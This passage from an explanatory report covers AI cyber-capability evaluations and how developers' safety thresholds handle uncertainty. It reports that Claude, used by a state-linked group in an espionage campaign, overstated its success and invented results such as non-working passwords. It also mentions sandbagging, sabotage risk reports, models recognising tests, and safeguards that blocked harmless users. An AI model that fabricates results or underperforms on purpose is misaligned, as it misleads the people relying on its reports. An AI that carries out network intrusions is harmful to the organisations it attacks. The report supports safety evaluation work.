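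The confusion arose because the university team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware, without marking it as research. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* adds that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory and that ESET had taken it for the work of criminals. But ESET's announcement had called the program a proof of concept, and its researchers had said that they had not seen it in any actual attack. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) notes that the news from NYU supported this view. ESET's technical assessment was therefore sound, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that criminals had new AI-powered ransomware.

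### A spying campaign with invented results

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made results up. For example, Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery.

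The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, not its success rate. An agent could do nine tenths of the work in 30 attacks and still fail in most of them. Claude also invented some results, so the attackers had to check what it told them, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. But the same rate of invented results is much less of an obstacle in hacking than in medical advice, because an attacker can test a password in seconds, while a patient may not find out that a chatbot's diagnosis was wrong until it is too late.

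Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other companies to look for. Because Anthropic could see the attackers' conversations with Claude, its report is good evidence that an agent did much of the work in a real operation. Outsiders could not see those conversations, so they cannot independently check the report's percentage.

### How much a larger budget adds

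Most tests limit how many tokens an agent may use. Until late 2025, this limit rarely mattered in hacking tests because agents got stuck long before they reached it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then tried much larger budgets, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

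Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points, to reach 55%, would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

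*More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), later expressed this in time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to tasks that take about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because when AISI described the task set earlier in the year, its longest task took an expert an estimated 12 hours, but a sevenfold difference is still large.

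A small token budget cuts off long tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take. It also understates progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon doubled in about five eighths of the time.

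*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows its standard limit of 2.5 million tokens is low, but keeps it so that it can compare new models with old ones. Using that limit, AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the limit. When AISI removed the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

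Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, much as METR had found with Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks. AISI suspects that budget matters most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. Agents can usually do both when hacking. AISI could not tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from software that condensed their notes so they could keep working.

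### Claude Mythos on undefended networks

Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to take over from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

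Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the 32-step cyber range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles; no model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the machinery.

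A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when a whole set of results improves. An evaluation of the first version would not have shown that a model with the same product name could finish Cooling Tower a short time later.

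These ranges were also easier to attack than a real company's network. The agent began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through (0.95³²). AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

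The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on a defended network, with sensors recording what they did. It gave them no supporting software, to measure what each model could do alone. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. But adding such software erased the firm's ranking of the models, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The test without it had understated the threat the other models would pose to a company if an attacker had the software.

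### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 the dispute moved from test networks to the public web. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Researchers had reported the flaws after AI-assisted audits. OpenAI called PHP2Shell "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found it before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

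People had found part of the problem earlier. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, developed working attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the issue. The AI therefore contributed at least partly by helping skilled people recognise how dangerous a known fault was. This contribution is still considerable, because the experts who looked at the fault in 2024 had reached the wrong conclusion.

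Many specialists expected a wave of break-ins as soon as the fixes became public, and Whittaker admits to being one of them. On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that there had been no initial wave of mass break-ins, but that much of the internet was still vulnerable.

Other accounts sound more alarming. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and describes "mass activity" shortly after them. Ferreira's full headline, from early November, describes the exploit as ravaging servers. If the activity was mostly attempts, these accounts conflict less than they seem to, since an attacker can try thousands of servers in an afternoon and get into very few. By 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the profession had overreacted.

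The lack of mass break-ins is weak evidence that the danger was small, because the researchers had warned the largest web hosts months ahead, the details mostly stayed secret, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker thinks the warning probably prevented many break-ins, but that the difficulty was luck and the next flaws may be easier to exploit. The early attempts to exploit the flaws don't refute OpenAI, because the researchers had reported the flaws months before. But they do suggest that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

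### Zero Energy

After The Last Ones, AISI set out to build a network that would hold out longer. It spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many of the practices recommended to real companies. AISI also left out the planted weakness that earlier ranges had contained, so the agents would have to find a way in that the designers had not intended. This addresses Glazunov and Brand's complaint that a test always contains a flaw to find.

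OpenAI's two newest large models got through anyway, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
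| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

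Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 74% on this network. That is high by the standards of the agents discussed so far, but repeating the attack on the same target gives no information about how the model would do on a different company's network.

Three conditions made the result more impressive than an ordinary attacker's would be. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Turning off the safeguards was right for measuring capability, but it means the result does not apply to someone using the public version. The result is better evidence of what attackers could do if they got around the safeguards, or if a model without safeguards became as capable. In 2025 tests,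 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. It has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this may not hold for the latest jumps in capability.

### What attackers and defenders have done with it

The clearest successes outside test networks come from skilled people working with models. Calif's work on PHP is one example. Another comes from the AI Security Institute, which reports that its engineers and security staff spent two weeks using several models to search a copy of its research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

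Finding a fault is only part of an attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the faulty code may not run in the version a company uses, or may not lead to anything an attacker wants. Finding faults in real software is also a poor measure of a model's ability, because the result depends on the choice of target, the operators' skill and luck, and nobody can repeat the discovery once the fault is public. Attacks on test networks can be repeated, but until December these networks were so easy to beat that they could not show whether a model could beat a strong network or only a weak one.

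As of December 2026, there is good evidence that models can find serious flaws in widely used software with expert help, and that the best of them can take over a carefully built network without help. Anthropic's report is evidence that spies have used an agent for much of a real campaign. There is no comparable evidence on how often such attacks succeed against organisations whose staff are watching for them. AISI said in April that it planned to add active monitoring and live responses to its ranges. Zero Energy had no security team, so nobody knows how many of the 12 successful runs a security team would have stopped.

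## How do developers' safety thresholds treat these errors now?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability three months before AISI announced that the model had beaten Zero Energy. OpenAI had started tightening security before it gave that rating, on 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out a "Critical" rating. Since 2025, developers have repeatedly added safeguards because of similar uncertainty.

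Developers mostly write their own rules for these decisions, but the law increasingly refers to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires the developer to give regulators a safety framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit the EU and California rules.

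### Four sets of rules

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and the EU Code as published in July 2025. Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

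| Rules | What triggers action | Elicitation | Margin for error | Can real-world evidence lower an assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its judgement that a model has a listed capability | "Significant effort", with no fixed method | No fixed buffer, but one threshold counts expected progress | Yes, its reports weigh all relevant evidence |
| OpenAI | "High" capability before release, "Critical" during development | Aims to match what the expected attacker could get, with refusals removed | No number | Yes, through expert review and slower studies |
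| Google DeepMind | An alert on early-warning tests | Adds scaffolds that others are likely to build | The alert should come before the critical level | Yes, its safety review considers how likely misuse is |
| EU Code | Risk tiers that the developer defines | Must match likely attackers and guard against sandbagging | "Appropriate", with no number | Yes, monitoring after release informs the assessment |

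Google DeepMind's rules come closest to a built-in buffer. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off their alert for cyber attack capability. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, and it sped up work on safeguards.

All four sets of rules allow evidence from real use to change an assessment, but none specifies how much weight it should get. Such evidence can also raise the assessed risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

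### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Under a *rule-out* approach, a developer must add safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. A model scores 65, but the testers think that better elicitation could add up to 20 points. Because the model might be able to score 85, the developer has to add the safeguards. If the rules instead required proof of danger, the developer could release the model without them.

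Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, small groups spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

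Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It did not claim that the model had crossed it, and said that it might relax the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. It ruled out the next threshold up. The trial scored written plans, so it provided no evidence that a novice could carry one out in a laboratory.

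OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, which it defined as able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The evidence came from written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and from outside testing by specialists. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition and was acting as a precaution.

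Neither company had results from a laboratory trial. Active Site's trial was still under way in July 2025, and its results would have been too imprecise to settle the question. Anthropic has since moved from doubt to a positive finding for later models. In its September 2026 card, it judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. But Mythos 5.1 is much stronger than Opus 4, so this finding doesn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

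### Astra

OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in only 25 days. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

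On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra had this level of capability. It did not claim that Astra had reached that level, but it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it was acting as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after further tests, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold.

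If that conclusion was right, waiting for proof could have left a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. This is the clearest case so far of a rule-out decision that appears justified, although the same company made both judgements.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". Astra reached it less than 17 months after the framework came out. The commentary also called the High threshold for cyber capability vague and said it was unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need from its safeguards against misuse.

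### Claude Mythos 5.2

The most recent comparable decisions concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2.

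Some of the evidence came from exercises in which people with relevant expertise used the model on difficult research problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

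If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times as fast. But the feasibility scores suggest that much of this work would not have succeeded, so someone who saw only the speedup could overestimate how close the model was to replacing a specialist. There was apparently no comparison group without the model, so the time saved is an estimate.

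Anthropic had used similar reasoning for Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports no improvement on several weaknesses that the company considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. So evidence about how a model performs in realistic work can already keep it below a threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. He also doubts that the method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. His first criticism is strong, because outsiders can't tell how close the decision was without knowing what would have changed it. But the decision may have made little practical difference to the safeguards. Anthropic's plan for a model that meets CB-2 is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and it had already released Opus 5.5 with expanded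 biological safeguards.

A company meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose AI developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

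In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing the next day that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

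Counting expected progress lets Anthropic respond before any model shows the capability in a test. However, the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. A finding about future models might not trigger that requirement.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have found that Mythos 5.2 itself met the threshold. He cites METR's estimate, published days before the card, that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes a doubling, but Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant.

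### How Anthropic gave up fixed buffers

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, told testers to use 1% as much computing for elicitation as for training the model, and to design tests with a sixfold buffer. A test should flag a model with a sixth of the effective computing (computing adjusted for better methods) that would make it dangerous. If a model fell just short of being flagged and Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase in effective computing, the model would still be at only about two thirds of the dangerous level.

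Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It explained in its policy's change log that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. It replaced the numbers with more general requirements that testers match the effort likely attackers would make and estimate informally how further research would improve the model. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or be "overly conservative". It would now have to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

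Anthropic had already struggled to follow the first policy. In 2024, it admitted in its record of updates (Anthropic, 2026) that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk was low, but these lapses show that a numerical buffer offers little protection if nobody can measure it.

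Anthropic also decided that one of its original triggers was set too low to justify ASL-3 safeguards. Its first policy would have required these stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. From 2024, this capability led only to more testing and faster preparation.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the list of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from theft. This is a reasonable argument about novices with weapons, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to apply it.

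In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research at the time, but warned that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It began publishing reports on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, so that its safety argument would not depend entirely on the model being below the threshold.

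Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the new policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

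Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold and whether the benefits justify the risks. This is more informative than a pass or fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But requiring a company to discuss what it believes is weaker than requiring it to show that a model is far from a threshold. Anthropic can now say that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and it is hard to tell whether that would have satisfied the 2024 rule.

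Anthropic's claim that the science is immature has outside support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still list practical thresholds for biological and chemical risk among the most urgent research priorities.

### What an outside assessment found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers in 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

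All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. One framework calls for testers to match likely attackers' resources when eliciting a model's capabilities but hardly describes those resources, so an outsider can't judge whether a week of prompting is a fair imitation of an attack.

Several developers also measured risk relative to their competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could let standards weaken across the industry, since each company can point to the others. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's 2026 policy requires both its board and the trust that oversees the company to approve the report if the company relies heavily on such a comparison to justify going ahead.

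The scores involve subjective judgement and measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite. A developer with a vague framework could still test carefully, but outsiders would have no way to hold it to doing so.

### How much access outside evaluators get

Outside testers can compensate for a vague framework only if they can examine the model properly. The EU Code requires developers to give them "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

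| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

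Better access and more time can help testers avoid both missed abilities and false alarms. Testers who can train the model further may find an ability that prompting misses, and those with more time can rerun a surprising result to check whether it was a fluke.

Outside evaluators' access to models varies widely. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This was more access than AL1 requires, but METR based its assessment mainly on the information Anthropic provided and ran only a few tests of its own.

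METR (2026) recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. It was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR refers readers to its later assessment of the company, for which it had much more internal information.

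The main objections to deeper access are that testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, that supervising them takes up employees' time, and that long evaluations could delay releases. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think developers could manage most of them with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a staff member to coordinate the testing. They also note that some technical tools for sharing a model securely are not yet efficient enough for routine use.

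Developers have made similar points about their own tests. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. One round had finished three days late because the team was improving its elicitation. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These burdens are real, but Anthropic's experience also supports giving outside testers more time, since rushed testers are more likely to miss an ability.

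Anthropic's current policy separates outside review from model releases, which avoids most of the conflict with release dates. Reviewers of a Risk Report receive a nearly complete version and have 30 days to publish their comments. The company calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. Reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but the model may already be in use by then.

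### Publicity and blocked users

Some critics think developers are too quick to find danger. A rating such as "Critical" also advertises how powerful a model is, and alarming reports may encourage rules that hurt competitors. After Anthropic reported the Chinese spying campaign in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

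One answer is that precautionary findings can burden the developer. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A company that only wanted attention could have announced the rating without doing any of this. However, OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the doubt about Astra was not the only reason for these measures.

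A high cost also doesn't prove that a finding is correct. Independent testing is a better answer to the charge that such findings are publicity. AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's rating in this way, but Opus 4's provisional rating in 2025 had no comparable outside confirmation.

The burden on legitimate users is easier to document. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate were 4% and one session in 10,000 were malicious, they would interrupt about 400 sessions for every malicious one. The effect on each user was limited because a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

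Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic had come to see most of the original blocks as unnecessary. It still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it accepted that the cyber safeguards would block some harmless work while it improved them.

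Anthropic's other remedy is to loosen restrictions for approved users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. This lets the company keep a cautious threshold for the public without denying the model to every specialist. A virologist whose organisation has not been approved still has to use the restricted version.

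## How should a safety threshold allow for errors in both directions?

Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it could not confidently say how large a buffer should be. A developer can instead work out a margin from how uncertain its estimate of the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, but it first has to decide what it is estimating.

### Choosing an attacker

Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on who is using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an attacker's route to causing harm as a ladder. Some rungs are already in place, AI can add others, and the rest are missing. The same model may complete the ladder for a trained specialist but leave an amateur far from the top. A threshold should therefore specify an attacker's skill, budget, time and number of attempts, and evaluators should estimate that attacker's chance of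 success.

Suppose a criminal group uses an agent to break into companies' networks, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The group knows at once whether it has got in, and it doesn't mind which company it robs. If it tries 50 similar companies and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of at least one success, so pass@k is the right measure. Now suppose a spy wants to get into one particular company, with the same 5% chance per attempt. If each failure carries a 10% chance that the company notices and shuts the spy out for good, the spy's overall chance never rises above about 34%, however many attempts the budget allows.

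Suppose an amateur attempts a laboratory project with four stages, each of which takes weeks and has a 60% chance of working. All four must work, so the project has a 13% chance of success. If a model raises the chance for one planning stage from 60% to 90%, the project's chance rises only to 19%. Without the model, five attempts at the whole project would give a 50% chance of at least one success. But if the amateur can't tell which attempt worked and can use only one of the results, the chance that it works is still 13%. For this attacker, the right measure is how reliably a single attempt succeeds.

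The number of attackers matters too, because a success rate that would be tolerable for a rare type of attacker may be intolerable for a common one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm separately for several tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states, by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. By this formula, 10,000 amateur attempts with a 1% success rate and $100,000 of damage per success do twice as much harm as ten state attempts with a 50% success rate and $1 million of damage per success.

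An estimate based on a named attacker's resources covers misuse by people, but not sabotage by a model acting by itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that testers looking for sabotage have no human level of skill to match, and must get close to the true limit of the model's abilities.

### Two corrections that do not cancel

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on a proxy task for the chosen attack. Better elicitation would raise that figure, and real conditions would lower it. Testers can make both corrections in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Unlike corrections in percentage points, these can't push the estimate below zero or above 100%. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, and a 20% rate has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39.

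Say the testers think that this attacker's elicitation would add 1.5 to the log-odds, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 0.7. They think that real conditions would subtract 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The central estimate is then −1.39 + 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.89, which is a 29% chance of success. If the errors in the two corrections are independent, the standard deviation of the result is:

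√(0.7² + 0.8²) = 1.06

If the errors also follow a bell curve, there is a 95% probability that the attacker's true chance of success is between 5% and 77%. Suppose the developer considers the model dangerous if that chance is above 50%. This threshold is about 0.83 standard deviations above the central estimate, so there is about a 20% probability that the model exceeds it.

The corrections partly offset each other, but their uncertainties add up. Even if the corrections cancelled exactly and left the central estimate at 20%, the probability of being over the danger line would be about 10%. A developer who ignored both errors because they seemed to cancel would miss that risk. Making only one correction is also misleading, since the estimate would be 53% with only the elicitation correction and 8% with only the deployment correction.

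These numbers are invented, but real results vary at least as much. In the same units, METR's extra elicitation of GPT-4 in 2024 added about 0.4, while Palisade's set-up added about 2.6 to GPT-4o's score on hacking puzzles. When members of the public used chatbots, their success at naming a medical condition was about 3.6 lower than that of the chatbots alone, but their success at choosing the right action was only 0.5 lower. None of these studies involved an attacker, so they illustrate how much such corrections can vary but can't be used to set the right values.

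### When is the chance of danger high enough to act?

Let *q* be the probability that the model is over the danger line, *F* the cost of a false alarm (restricting a harmless model) and *M* the cost of a miss (leaving a dangerous model without safeguards). Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and going without them has an expected cost of *qM*. The developer should add safeguards when the second cost is larger, which is when:

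*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%. The 20% chance of danger in the example is well above that, so the developer should add safeguards even though the model is probably not dangerous. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 0.8 with safeguards and 4 without. The conclusion would change only if a miss were less than about four times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer doesn't need to know the ratio precisely.

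The rule is standard decision theory. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it to decide when to approve a manufacturing capability that might fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the equivalent rule for releasing an AI model.

In its simplest form, the rule assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half, *M* in the formula becomes *M*/2 and the cut-off rises to 9%. Safeguards that prevent little are harder to justify, although their weakness may be a reason to consider stronger measures.

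The same calculation gives a safety margin. The probability of danger falls to 4.8% when the central estimate is about 14.5%, which corresponds to a test score of about 9%. Under these assumptions, a developer worried about a 50% success rate should therefore act on any score above about 9%. If better research halved both standard deviations, the developer could wait until the score reached 20%. This margin shrinks as testers learn more, which is an advantage over a fixed buffer.

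### Changing the assumptions

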